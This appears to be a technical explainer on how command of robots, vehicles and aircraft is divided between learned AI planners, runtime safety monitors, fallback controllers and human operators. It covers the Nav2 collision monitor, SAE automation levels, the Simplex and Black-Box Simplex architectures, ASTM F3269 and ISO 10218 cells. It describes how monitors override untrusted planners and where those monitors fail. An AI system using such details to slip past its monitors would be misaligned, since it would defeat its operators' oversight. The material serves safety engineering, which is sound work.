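# Physical authority in robotic control: how command of a machine's motion is divided between an AI planner, a safety monitor and a human operator

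## Who can move a machine: planners, monitors and operators

A robot or vehicle moves when a command reaches its actuators, the parts that turn a signal into motion or force, such as motors or brakes. In an automated machine, several parties can send commands, and some can block them. A planner, which is software and often a learned AI model, chooses what the machine should do next. A safety monitor checks the machine's state or the planner's commands against limits, and can reject a command or substitute another. An operator, who may be beside the machine or far away, can instruct it, stop it or take control of it. Each of them holds some physical authority, which is a right, built into the machine, to have a command reach the actuators or to block another party's command.

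"Right" here means what the wiring and code allow, which can differ from a person's legal status or job title. A person who is legally the driver has no authority in this sense if the brake pedal is not connected to the brakes. A part that nobody thinks of as being in charge, such as a timer, may determine whether the machine moves at all.

### From a job to a turning wheel

A warehouse robot is a good example because much of its software is public. Nav2 is an open-source navigation package for robots that run the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework in which separate programs exchange messages. The chain of command starts with a fleet dispatcher, which gives the robot a unit of work, such as one pick from a shelf. Nav2's *Navigation Servers* describes two ways to build a fleet. In one, the central dispatcher tracks every robot's position, battery and current task, and the robot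 only does the job at hand. In the other, the robot handles more of this itself. For instance, it may check its charge in the middle of a job and return to its dock.

Nav2's path planner then uses a map of the whole area to compute a path from the robot's current position to the goal. A component that Nav2 calls the controller follows this path using a map of the immediate surroundings, often by projecting the robot's motion a short distance ahead. It outputs a velocity command consisting of a forward speed and a turning rate. Both components are part of the planner in the broad sense, because together they choose what the machine does next.

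A motor can't use a forward speed and a turning rate directly. For a robot with a driven wheel on each side, ros2_control's *diff_drive_controller* does the conversion. Write v for the forward speed, ω for the turning rate, b for the distance between the wheels and r for their radius. The wheels must then spin at these rates:

- left wheel: (v − ωb/2) / r
- right wheel: (v + ωb/2) / r

The sample settings specify wheels 0.40 m apart with a radius of 0.02 m. A command to drive at 0.5 m/s while turning left at 0.5 radians per second becomes 20 radians per second for the left wheel and 30 for the right. Even this low level has some authority, because an engineer can give the component speed and acceleration limits that apply whatever the planner commands. The component has no such limits until someone enters them. If someone enters the wrong wheel radius, the robot travels faster or slower than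 every layer above has calculated.

### What can intervene on the way down

An engineer can insert a monitor between Nav2's controller and the wheels. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* describes an independent program that filters the velocity command and passes it on unchanged, scaled down or set to zero. The program normally reads the sensors directly instead of using the planner's map, so errors in the map do not affect it. It takes about 4 to 5 milliseconds to process a laser scan of 360 points, and up to about 20 milliseconds to process a depth camera's cloud of 24,000 points.

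Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* describes four kinds of zone that the engineer can draw around the robot. A stop zone halts the robot when enough sensor points, four by default, fall inside it. A slowdown zone cuts the speed by a set ratio, and a limit zone caps it. An approach zone estimates the time to a collision and reduces the speed so that this time never falls below a chosen value. With a value of 2 seconds and an obstacle 1 m ahead, the robot may move at no more than 0.5 m/s. If several zones trigger at once, the strictest one applies.

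This monitor is ordinary software without safety certification, and another program can switch it off while the robot is running. Commercial robots add hardware for which the maker can state a failure rate. Omron's *Mobile Robot LD Safety Guide*, which covers a family of factory and warehouse robots, gives the probability of a dangerous failure in the laser's object detection as 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for several models. This figure covers breakdowns but not slow travel, when the laser's protective fields do not apply. The robots observe those fields only above 300 mm/s, or 225 mm/s on certain models. Below that speed, a robot still uses the scanner to avoid obstacles, but the bumper or rear sensor that stays active has no safety rating.

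MiR, another manufacturer, warns in its *General safety precautions* that its robot's safety laser scanners, the only safety-rated sensors on board, cover a single plane and are not meant to detect forklift forks or pallets. Cameras may detect objects at other heights, but they are not safety-rated. The planner's map can include "forbidden zones" around a staircase, but MiR tells customers to install a physical barrier there as well, because a robot whose position estimate is wrong can drive straight into a forbidden zone. The planner therefore tends to have more information about the surroundings, though it is less dependable than the certified monitor's, and some hazards are missing from both.

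A person can intervene at several points in the same chain by changing the job at the dispatcher, steering with a joystick, or pressing a red emergency-stop button on the robot. Nav2 also allows a last recovery step that alerts an operator by e-mail, text message or Slack if the robot is still stuck after clearing false obstacles from the map, backing up and spinning in place. An operator who reads a text message at a desk is much less able to prevent a collision than someone with a hand near the button.

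### Five rights

"Who is in control?" is too coarse a question for a machine like this. It helps to separate five rights.

| Right | What it permits | Holder in the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| To propose | Suggesting a motion that another party may still reject | The path planner and Nav2's controller |
| To command | Having one's chosen motion reach the actuators | Whichever source currently gets through to the wheels |
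| To veto | Blocking a command without choosing the motion that replaces it | The collision monitor, through its stop zone |
| To take over | Replacing the current source of commands with another | A person with a joystick |
| To stop | Bringing the machine to rest | Anyone within reach of an emergency-stop button, and the safety laser |

On a level floor, vetoing a robot's command also stops it, since a robot that receives no velocity stands still. Blocking the planner's command in an aircraft at 400 knots is dangerous unless something else tells the control surfaces what to do. The monitor therefore needs a fallback controller, a simpler and better verified program that can fly the aircraft once the monitor has rejected the planner, and a rule for when to switch. Other monitors alter a command without replacing it. Engineers call a monitor a safety filter if it changes the command as little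 as possible to keep it within safe limits, and Nav2's approach zone works roughly that way.

Authority to stop a machine is separate from authority to restart it. After someone presses the emergency stop on one of Omron's LD robots, a person must deliberately restore motor power. After the safety laser triggers a stop, power returns automatically in 2 seconds, so only a person can keep the planner interrupted.

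### The arbiter, and what silence means

When two sources send commands at once, a switch or rule called the arbiter decides whose command goes through. ROS has a small package for this called twist_mux. Each source gets a priority from 0 to 255 and a timeout, and the arbiter passes on commands from the highest-priority source that has sent one within its timeout. In the example configuration, a joystick and a tablet have priority 100, a keyboard 90 and the navigation software 10, all with a timeout of half a second. Anyone who moves the joystick therefore takes over at once.

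If the joystick stops sending when the person lets go, its claim expires half a second later and the navigation software starts driving again. The person may have wanted that, or they may have expected the robot to stay where they left it. To hold it there, they need a lock, a separate signal that blocks sources below a given priority. A lock with a timeout fails safely because the arbiter treats it as closed if its signal stops. If a source's timeout is zero, its claim never expires, so a joystick that broke after its first message could keep blocking the planner.

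Other parts of the chain can also stop sending messages, with different effects. By default, the ros2_control component stops the wheels after 0.5 seconds without a new command, by which time a robot moving at 1 m/s has travelled half a metre on the old one. The collision monitor stops the robot when a sensor stops sending data, but its default timeout is 2 seconds, or two metres at the same speed. Nav2's sample configuration sets the general timeout to 5 seconds and the laser scanner's to 0.2 seconds. Setting the value to zero disables the check. The monitor itself stops publishing its zero-velocity command after a second by default, partly so that another system can move the robot away from the obstacle.

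Setting each of these numbers is a decision about authority, and so is choosing the order of the parts. If an engineer places the arbiter after the collision monitor, the joystick's commands reach the wheels unfiltered, and the operator can drive the robot into a shelf. If the arbiter comes before the monitor, the monitor can block the operator's commands. Either order may be right, depending on whether the more likely danger is a careless operator or a monitor that has stopped the robot in a doorway because it detected an obstacle that isn't there.

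### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Researchers who study how people and machines work together distinguish ability, authority, control and responsibility, which people confuse in ordinary speech. Ability is having the means and skill to perceive the situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out, including resources such as time. Authority is what the designers allow a party to do, and it is not much use without ability. The authority to steer is separate from the authority to change who steers. Control is what a party actually does to influence events, and a party with both ability and authority may still fail to exercise it. Responsibility is a duty that somebody assigns in advance and that later serves as the basis for blame.

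The four should fit together in a certain order:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A party should be responsible only for what it has the authority to influence, and have authority only over what it can handle. Either condition can fail. A safety officer who must answer for a robot's collisions but has no way to stop it lacks authority. A supervisor with a working stop button but only half a second's warning has authority but lacks the ability to use it. This second failure is harder to spot because the safeguard exists on paper. In both cases, someone who could not have changed the outcome is blamed, and the danger remains without an effective check. Fixing this requires giving somebody more time, better information or a working control, because reassigning responsibility does not reduce the danger.

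Designers sometimes break the order knowingly. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, let the car take over in emergencies when the driver would react too slowly. The driver could still override the car, despite being judged unable to respond in time, because the law at the time required it. Many designers believe the human must always have final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argued against making this an absolute rule and used probability theory to support transfers of authority that the machine initiates.

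A transfer can also go wrong when both parties have the ability and the authority. If the driver believes the car is steering while the car's software has recorded that the driver is, nobody is steering. The opposite error, where both steer, is mostly an annoyance and easier to resolve. HAVEit guarded against the first error with "interlocked transitions", in which the car gave up control only after it detected evidence that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel together with force on the wheel or a pedal. If it detected no such evidence, the car brought itself to a safe stop.

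### Minimal risk conditions and the SAE levels

For road vehicles, the usual reference for such a stop is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or an automated driving system (ADS) may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. An ADS is hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task, even if only under set conditions.

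A minimal risk condition may be a stop on the shoulder, but it may also be a stop in the current lane with traffic coming up behind, so the risk may not be small. If a failure disables the ADS and another vehicle function stops the car in its lane, SAE International classes that as a failure mitigation strategy rather than a minimal risk condition, although a driver approaching from behind would see no difference. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a commentary on the term's ambiguity.

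The same document defines the levels of driving automation. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while a driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 an ADS does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to respond when it issues a request to intervene. The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system needs no such person because it can reach a minimal risk condition on its own, and a Level 5 system is also not limited to set conditions.

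Up to Level 3, the system must release control as soon as the user asks. At Level 3, this is because the user may notice a fault that the ADS does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. At Levels 4 and 5, the system may delay the handover. For example, a car in a tight curve might hand over control gradually, and one in a fast, closely spaced convoy might leave the convoy first. Some Level 4 and 5 vehicles have no driver controls. They may have an emergency lever for passengers, but the ADS still determines how and where to stop.

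The levels do not settle most other questions of authority. SAE International calls them "technical rather than legal". The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it intended the feature to do, and no test can establish it. A user who has fallen asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as the person ready to take over, although unable to do so. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scheme because it acts only for a moment, so a car's level does not show whether a monitor can brake hard in an emergency. The document avoids the word "control" for the roles of driver and system, partly because saying that a driver "does not have control" could wrongly suggest that the person has lost all authority.

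### What to ask of any such machine

To establish who can move a machine, we need to know who can propose a motion, command it, veto it, take over and stop the machine, which a level of autonomy or a job title doesn't tell us. We also need to know what information each of them acts on, such as a laser scan at shin height, a map, a video feed or a text message. Each has a limited time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which acting would help, and we need to compare that with the time they need. When two of them disagree, whose command reaches the actuators depends on how the machine is built. A manual may give the operator the final word, but if the monitor sits between the joystick and the wheels, it can block the operator's commands.

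## The Simplex architecture: a simple controller that can take over from a complex one

The Simplex architecture is the classic way to give a safety monitor a fallback controller for when blocking a command isn't enough. It pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified, and it passes on the complex controller's commands only while the simple one could still take over safely. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues described it in 1998. Its original purpose, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while it was running. The general approach of monitoring an unverified controller in operation and overriding it when safety requires is now called runtime assurance.

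### Checking the result instead of the program

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose we have a slow sorting program that we have proved correct and a fast one that we can't verify. We let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a small verified program checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the list fails the check, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it instead. The output is always correct, and it would still be correct if a person sorted the list by hand in place of the fast program.

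This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. Nobody can establish that a single steering command, such as a rudder movement, is right just by looking at it, so Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to. The command is rejected if the simple controller might not be able to recover from that state. Otherwise it goes through, even if it is a poor one.

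The Boeing 777's flight controls follow this principle. The normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha was writing. While the normal controller is in command, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

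Papers on Simplex usually call the complex part the "advanced controller". In a robot this is the planner. The simple part is the fallback controller, and a "decision module" combines the jobs of safety monitor and arbiter. They work in a cycle:

1. The planner reads the machine's state and proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out where that command could take the machine before the next chance to intervene.
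3. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from all of those states, the planner's command goes to the actuators.
4. Otherwise the fallback's command goes to the actuators.

The planner can therefore always propose commands, but its authority to control the robot is conditional. The fallback controller doesn't have to be able to do the planner's job. A delivery drone's fallback, for example, might only be able to land. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex.

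### The recoverable set

The recoverable set is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. A monitor that switched to the fallback only after a safety rule was broken would always act too late.

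Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the set precisely. Write s for the machine's present state, u for a command, f(s, u) for the state one time step later, and β(s) for the command that the fallback would send in state s. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states with these two properties:

- R contains no unsafe state.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

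The decision module must replace u with β(s) whenever f(s, u) would fall outside R. To prove that this keeps the machine safe, suppose the machine is in R now. If the planner's command would keep it in R, the module passes that command through. Otherwise the module sends the fallback's command, which keeps the machine in R by the second property. In both cases the machine is still in R one step later, so a machine that starts in R never leaves it and never reaches an unsafe state. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works or how well, so nobody has to verify the planner.

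It does depend on a number of other things, and all of them have to be true:

- The machine starts inside the recoverable set.
- The monitor's estimate of the state is correct, or its error is within a margin that the switching rule allows for.
- The model f predicts the machine's motion correctly, including the effect of disturbances such as wind.
- The fallback keeps the machine in the set from every state in it.
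- The monitor, arbiter and fallback run on time, and the actuators obey them.
- No fault in the planner can corrupt any of those parts.

The design also assumes that the engineer knows the full range of commands the planner can send. Real monitors check at intervals, so the switching rule has to cover anything the planner might do between checks. It is best to base that range on hardware limits, such as the motor's maximum torque, because a software update may change the commands the planner tends to send.

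In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues checked this kind of argument at NASA with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. Their model treats the planner as a black box and assumes that the monitor samples the state at least once every τ seconds. In an example where one drone follows another, they could prove safety only after adding an upper limit on τ, which also gave them a requirement for the sensors.

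Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the planner. Any of the six conditions can fail in practice, and a bad planner will test them more often.

### When a robot has to start braking

Consider a robot driving straight at a shelf, with a fallback that simply brakes as hard as it can. Write v for its speed, a for the greatest acceleration the planner could command, b for the deceleration under braking, and T for the delay. The delay runs from a check at which the monitor lets the planner continue to the moment when the brakes would take hold after the next check. In the worst case the planner accelerates at full power during all of it:

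- distance covered before braking: vT + aT²/2
- speed when the brakes take hold: v + aT
- distance covered while braking: (v + aT)² / (2b)

The monitor must switch to the fallback at the first check where the gap to the shelf is no larger than the two distances combined:

d = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)² / (2b)

A robot moving toward a shelf at 2 m/s can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s², with a delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes take hold. If it accelerates throughout the delay, it covers 0.42 m and reaches 2.2 m/s, then travels another 1.21 m while braking. The monitor must therefore switch controllers while the robot is at least 1.63 m from the shelf. An engineer who assumed a constant speed during the delay would get 1.40 m, and in the worst case the robot would hit the shelf at almost 1 m/s.

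Changing only the delay gives these distances:

| Delay | Before braking | While braking | Switch by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.21 m | 1.10 m | 1.31 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.42 m | 1.21 m | 1.63 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.13 m | 1.56 m | 2.69 m |
| 1 s | 2.50 m | 2.25 m | 4.75 m |

A delay increases the switching distance by more than the distance the robot covers while waiting, because the robot is also moving faster when it starts to brake. With these values, each centimetre covered during the delay adds 1.5 cm to the switching distance. With a delay of 2 seconds, the default sensor timeout in Nav2's collision monitor, the robot would need 10 m if nothing else limited its speed.

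The result is just as sensitive to the brakes. If a wet floor reduces the deceleration to 1.5 m/s² and the monitor still switches at 1.63 m, the robot can hit the shelf at 1.1 m/s even if the software works correctly. The engineer can allow for a wet floor by setting the monitor to switch at 2.03 m, but then the robot will brake earlier than necessary whenever the floor is dry.

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback needs room to turn. One of the NASA examples keeps a drone inside a circular airspace. The planner controls the drone freely in an inner circle, and when the drone enters the surrounding ring, the fallback turns it back towards the centre. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus twice the turning radius. For a drone that flies at up to 20 m/s, with one check a second and a turning radius of 50 m, the minimum width is 120 m.

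### What happens when the fallback is late

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds the delay into a programming framework for robots. The monitor runs once every period Δ, and the fallback runs at least that often. The machine may pass one check and fail the next, a period later, and the fallback may take up to another period to act. The monitor therefore computes every state the machine could reach within 2Δ under any commands, and switches to the fallback if any of those states is unsafe. With a period of 0.1 seconds, 2Δ is the 0.2-second delay in the shelf example.

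The team tested the framework on a surveillance drone, in flight and in simulation. The simulated drone flew about 1,505 km in 104 hours between randomly chosen points. A fallback took control and averted a potential failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had correctly triggered the switch, but the computer hadn't run the fallback in time. The software ran on an ordinary operating system, which doesn't guarantee that a program will start at a given moment. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes.

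One of the proof's conditions was false, so these crashes don't refute it. But they show that a proof about software guarantees little on a computer that doesn't meet its assumptions. The set-up also simplified the problem in other ways: all obstacles were stationary and known in advance, there was no wind, and the software that estimated the drone's position was assumed to be trustworthy.

### Obstacles the monitor misses

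Most robots have to find their obstacles with sensors, and a monitor can't brake for a shelf it hasn't detected. The obvious remedy is to give the monitor the planner's camera and neural network, but then it depends on the very component it is supposed to check. Perception Simplex, a version of the architecture for automated cars, instead gives the monitor a simple geometric method for finding obstacles in the data from a lidar, a laser scanner. As Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain, engineers can prove that this method will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

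y ≥ kx + b

where k and b here are constants that depend on the sensor and the method. The guarantee thus covers tall obstacles at long range and low ones only close up. This in turn limits the speed. If the monitor on the warehouse robot could be sure of detecting a low pallet only at 1 m, the robot would have to stay below about 1.45 m/s, because at 2 m/s it needs 1.63 m. The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, and the monitor's one response is a full stop.

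Synergistic Simplex, which Sha co-authored, tries to make the monitor less quick to override the planner. When the planner's command fails the check, the monitor sends back the limits that the command violated and requests another. It overrides the planner only if the second command fails too. The monitor may also use selected outputs of the learned software, which safety standards normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues allow it to use lane markings detected by a neural network, for example, because the lane detector and the obstacle detector don't use each other's results. Both still rely on the same sensor data, though, so a dirty or broken sensor could cause errors in both at once.

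*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presented a different approach, from the aerospace company Collins. In a demonstration, a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft by estimating the position of the centreline from camera images. Separate monitors used GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors to estimate how far the aircraft had strayed, and the system relied on whichever monitor had the smallest estimated error. To provoke mistakes, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

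They could also order the aircraft to slow down instead of halting it. A slower aircraft needs less room to stop, and the extra time may let the estimates improve. The warehouse robot would also benefit from slowing down, since at 1 m/s it doesn't have to switch to the simple controller until it is 0.58 m from the shelf.

Cofer's slides also raise the question of whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. For staying on a taxiway they probably can, because distance from the centreline is simple to check. It is much harder to think of a simple check for a robot handing a cup of hot tea to a child. Simplex depends on safety being easier to ensure than performance, which isn't true of every task.

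### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the fallback controller kept control permanently once it had taken over. That is acceptable in an experiment, but a delivery robot is of little use if the first pallet in its way triggers the fallback and the complex controller never regains control.

Returning control to the planner too soon causes a different problem, rapid switching that engineers call "chattering". Suppose the robot has braked to a halt 0.5 m from the shelf. At zero speed the switching distance is only 3 cm, so the braking rule alone would return control to the planner at once. If the planned path still runs through the shelf, the planner accelerates, the monitor brakes, and the robot lurches forward in short hops.

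Desai and colleagues prevent it with a second, smaller region inside the safe one. The planner gets control back only when the machine is in this inner region, from which no command could make it unsafe within two periods. The planner therefore keeps control for at least one period after each return. The fallback must bring the machine into the inner region within a finite time, and one that can only brake may fail to do so. If the inner region begins 1 m from the shelf and the robot has stopped at 0.5 m, it will stay there until somebody moves it, unless the fallback can also back away.

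The drone's battery had its own monitor, with two widely separated thresholds. The monitor took control from the planner when two more periods of the highest possible power use would leave too little charge to land from the drone's maximum height. It returned control only once the battery was above 85%.

Phan and colleagues proposed two other rules for returning control to a neural-network planner. One simulates the planner and the machine for a number of steps and returns control if the monitor wouldn't have to intervene during that time. The other requires the machine to be a set distance from the switching boundary. Neither rule affects safety, because the monitor can still switch back to the simple controller.

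They also retrained the planner while the fallback was in charge. During this time the planner runs in "shadow mode", which means that it keeps proposing commands that never reach the actuators, and a simulation works out what each would have done. They compared two training methods on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller has to keep balanced. In one, the fallback's command replaced each unrecoverable command and the planner learned from the replacement. In the other, the planner learned from its own bad command, with a large penalty attached. After a million training steps, the planners trained on the fallback's corrections still produced unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while the penalised planners produced none. If the results of a planner's mistakes are left out of its training, it may never learn to stop making them, so training a planner behind a monitor doesn't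 guarantee that it will be safe without one.

The caution built into Simplex can slow a robot down. In one of the SOTER tests, the drone flew between a series of points in an average of 10 seconds with the unsafe planner alone, 14 seconds with Simplex and 24 seconds with the fallback alone. In the long simulation, planners had control more than 96% of the time. The performance lost depends on how well engineers can map the recoverable set. If their proof covers only a small part of it, the monitor has to intervene at the edge of that part, often when there is no real danger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on switching rules, and notes that rules computed in advance take little computation to run but become overcautious when the underlying proof is restrictive. In *A Barrier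 Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), however, simulations of a small electricity grid switched to the fallback only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. Safety filters, such as those based on control barrier functions, are another way to reduce the performance loss.

### Black-Box Simplex: keeping a way out in memory

For many machines, nobody knows how to build a verified fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do without one by checking a specific escape plan at every step. The planner proposes its next command, and an unverified fallback adds further commands meant to bring the machine to safety. The monitor then simulates the whole sequence. If every state along the way is acceptable and the machine could keep repeating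 the last command forever, the monitor stores this sequence in place of the old one, and the planner's command goes to the actuators. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the sequence already in memory.

The machine needs a safe sequence to start with, such as standing still. After that, a new plan can replace the old one only if it passes the check, so the machine always has a safe sequence to follow, even if the planner and the fallback both produce nonsense. In a second theorem, about "transparency", the paper proves that the planner keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe sequence available, the fallback always finds one, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Safety alone requires only that the monitor never accept an unsafe plan, a condition that a monitor rejecting every plan would also meet.

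The team tested the design in a simulation where twelve robots on a circle each had to swap places with the robot opposite. The monitor rejected the proposed plan 10 times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the required minimum was 1.7.

A second set of tests used detailed models of F-16 aircraft converging on a point. The fallback was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500 feet usually used to define a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, two collided under the networks alone. Under Black-Box Simplex, the 15 aircraft fell into a pattern like a roundabout, which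 nobody had programmed, and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

In the four-aircraft test, both systems were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart and Black-Box Simplex only 1,600, so the planner's routes were much more direct. The method gains efficiency by using up nearly all of the spare distance. In the 15-aircraft test, the aircraft stayed only half a foot above the 1,500-foot separation limit, so a one-foot error in the simulation would have broken it. Engineers can make the check account for uncertainty, which took only about 2 milliseconds for seven robots on a laptop. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, so a single processor would need about 16 seconds to simulate one minute of flight for 15 aircraft, but the controllers choose a new command every two seconds. A late check doesn't endanger the aircraft, but the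 planner loses control of them.

The plan must also end in a safe state. A ground robot can stop, and a drone can land. The simulated F-16s began each test with a plan to circle indefinitely, which was possible because the simulation did not model fuel. A real aircraft would eventually run out, so circling only gives a person time to decide what to do next.

### ASTM F3269: Simplex as a standard for drones

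Aviation authorities normally want evidence, gathered during design, that each piece of software does what it should. Such evidence is hard to produce for a neural network. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by the standards organisation ASTM and usually cited as F3269-21, offers runtime assurance as an alternative or addition to this evidence. It revises a first edition from 2017. The standard is mainly for drones, but it also allows for crewed aircraft.

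The standard calls the planner a "complex function" and the fallback a "recovery function". A safety monitor and a switch sit between them, and output must come from exactly one source at any time. Before the other parts use the data, an "input manager" discards impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and checks whether independent measurements are consistent. This reduces the risk from bad sensors, although a plausible wrong reading may still pass.

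F3269 defines two boundaries. The outer one marks the limits that the aircraft must never cross, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole system. The inner one is the trigger threshold, at which the monitor switches to the recovery function. The space between them has to be large enough for the entire recovery, from the first sensor reading to the end of the manoeuvre. The standard goes through four possible outcomes:

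- The aircraft never reaches the threshold.
- It crosses the threshold, recovers and returns to the planner.
- It stays between the two boundaries under the recovery function.
- It crosses the outer boundary despite the recovery function.

The standard treats the possibility that no safe fallback exists as a question of "coverage". The designer has to work out the conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The system may operate only where the two overlap. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped draft the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that a designer who finds a gap must either develop another monitor or recovery function, or forbid flight in those conditions. They add that the monitor and the other protective parts, though smaller than the planner, need the level of assurance that the planner's job would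 otherwise have required. The manufacturer may then be able to update the planner without repeating most of the certification.

A person can fill either role. In one example, a learning autopilot has an automatic recovery function, and the pilot is a second backup who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. In Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter jets away from the ground, the pilot is the "complex function" and the machine takes over. A German cargo drone has a harsher fallback. If it leaves its permitted area, the system terminates the flight so that the drone can't reach a populated area. The aircraft may be lost, so describing a fallback as "safe" requires specifying who it protects.

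The standard requires designers to account for delays and prevent harmful jolts during a switch, using the word "shall". It only recommends, with "should", that they prevent chattering and keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, and it lets them decide what rate is acceptable. This seems a weak point, because too many false alarms, in which the monitor intervenes when there is no danger, could make an aircraft useless or tempt its operator to switch the monitor off.

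### From avoiding crashes to completing a mission

A planner can avoid every collision and still fail by skipping a delivery, driving through a restricted area or running out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the monitor's limits to cover such failures. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal within its fuel budget. The fallback controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

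They injected faults into the planner's commands in a highway simulator, with 108 runs for each method. Without any monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions. It also completed 44% with a Simplex monitor that checked only vehicle safety, which detected none of the mission faults because its limits did not cover checkpoints or fuel. The extended monitor raised the success rate to 73%. In another test, with a learned planner and 36 runs per method, the success rate rose from 28% to 75%.

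When the monitor looked only one step ahead, the car succeeded in 52% of missions and the fallback activated about 17 times per run, because the monitor detected problems too late to fix them. Looking four steps ahead raised the success rate to 72% and reduced activations to about 5 per run. Longer horizons brought almost no further improvement. When there were no faults, the four-step monitor wrongly rejected 8% of feasible commands.

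The fallback had activated in all 30 of the runs that still failed. Dense traffic was a factor in 21 of them. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the remaining problem is mostly recovery rather than detection, though in 9 of the 30 the monitor had also detected the mission fault late or not at all. Ordinary vehicle safety failed in 24 of the runs, which a true Simplex design is supposed to prevent. But the fallback used here, slowing down in lane, is sensible but unverified, and in dense traffic it can leave a car with nowhere safe to go.

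## An industrial robot cell: enabling switches, stops and separation distances

An arm bolted to a factory floor can nearly always stop safely, so a stop can serve as the fallback. Most of the rules for such a robot determine who may stop it, how quickly it must stop and who may restart it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes these rules as ISO 10218, in two parts. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the arm, its controller and the handheld programming unit. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished cell, including the gripper, the workpieces and the safeguards around them. Both replaced editions from 2011, and both apply only to workplaces that keep the public out.

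Following the standard is voluntary, but in the European Union a manufacturer who follows a "harmonised" standard can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, ISO 10218 gained this status on 7 September 2026.

Suppose an arm lifts metal castings from a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet. A learned model plans each grasp from camera images. A fence with one door surrounds the arm, and a technician occasionally goes in to adjust the gripper.

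### Who can start the arm

In automatic operation the planner commands the arm, and nobody is inside the fence. The fence door has an interlock, a switch that signals whether the door is open. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires the interlock to prevent the arm from starting while the door is open and to trigger a stop when somebody opens it. If a person could reach the arm before it stops, the door must also stay locked until the danger is over. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m in the 0.4 seconds a light arm might need to stop and 2.4 m in the 1.5 seconds a heavy one might need, so a heavier arm is more likely to require a lock.

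Before going in, the technician turns a mode selector from automatic to manual. The selector must lock in each position, and each position must correspond to a single mode. It is often a key switch, so the technician can take the key into the cell to prevent anyone outside from switching the arm back. *ISO 10218-1:2025—Robots And Robotic Devices Safety*, a summary from the American standards institute ANSI, mentions access codes as an alternative. The selected mode overrides every other mode, and only the emergency stop overrides it. The planner therefore loses authority over the arm as soon as manual mode is active.

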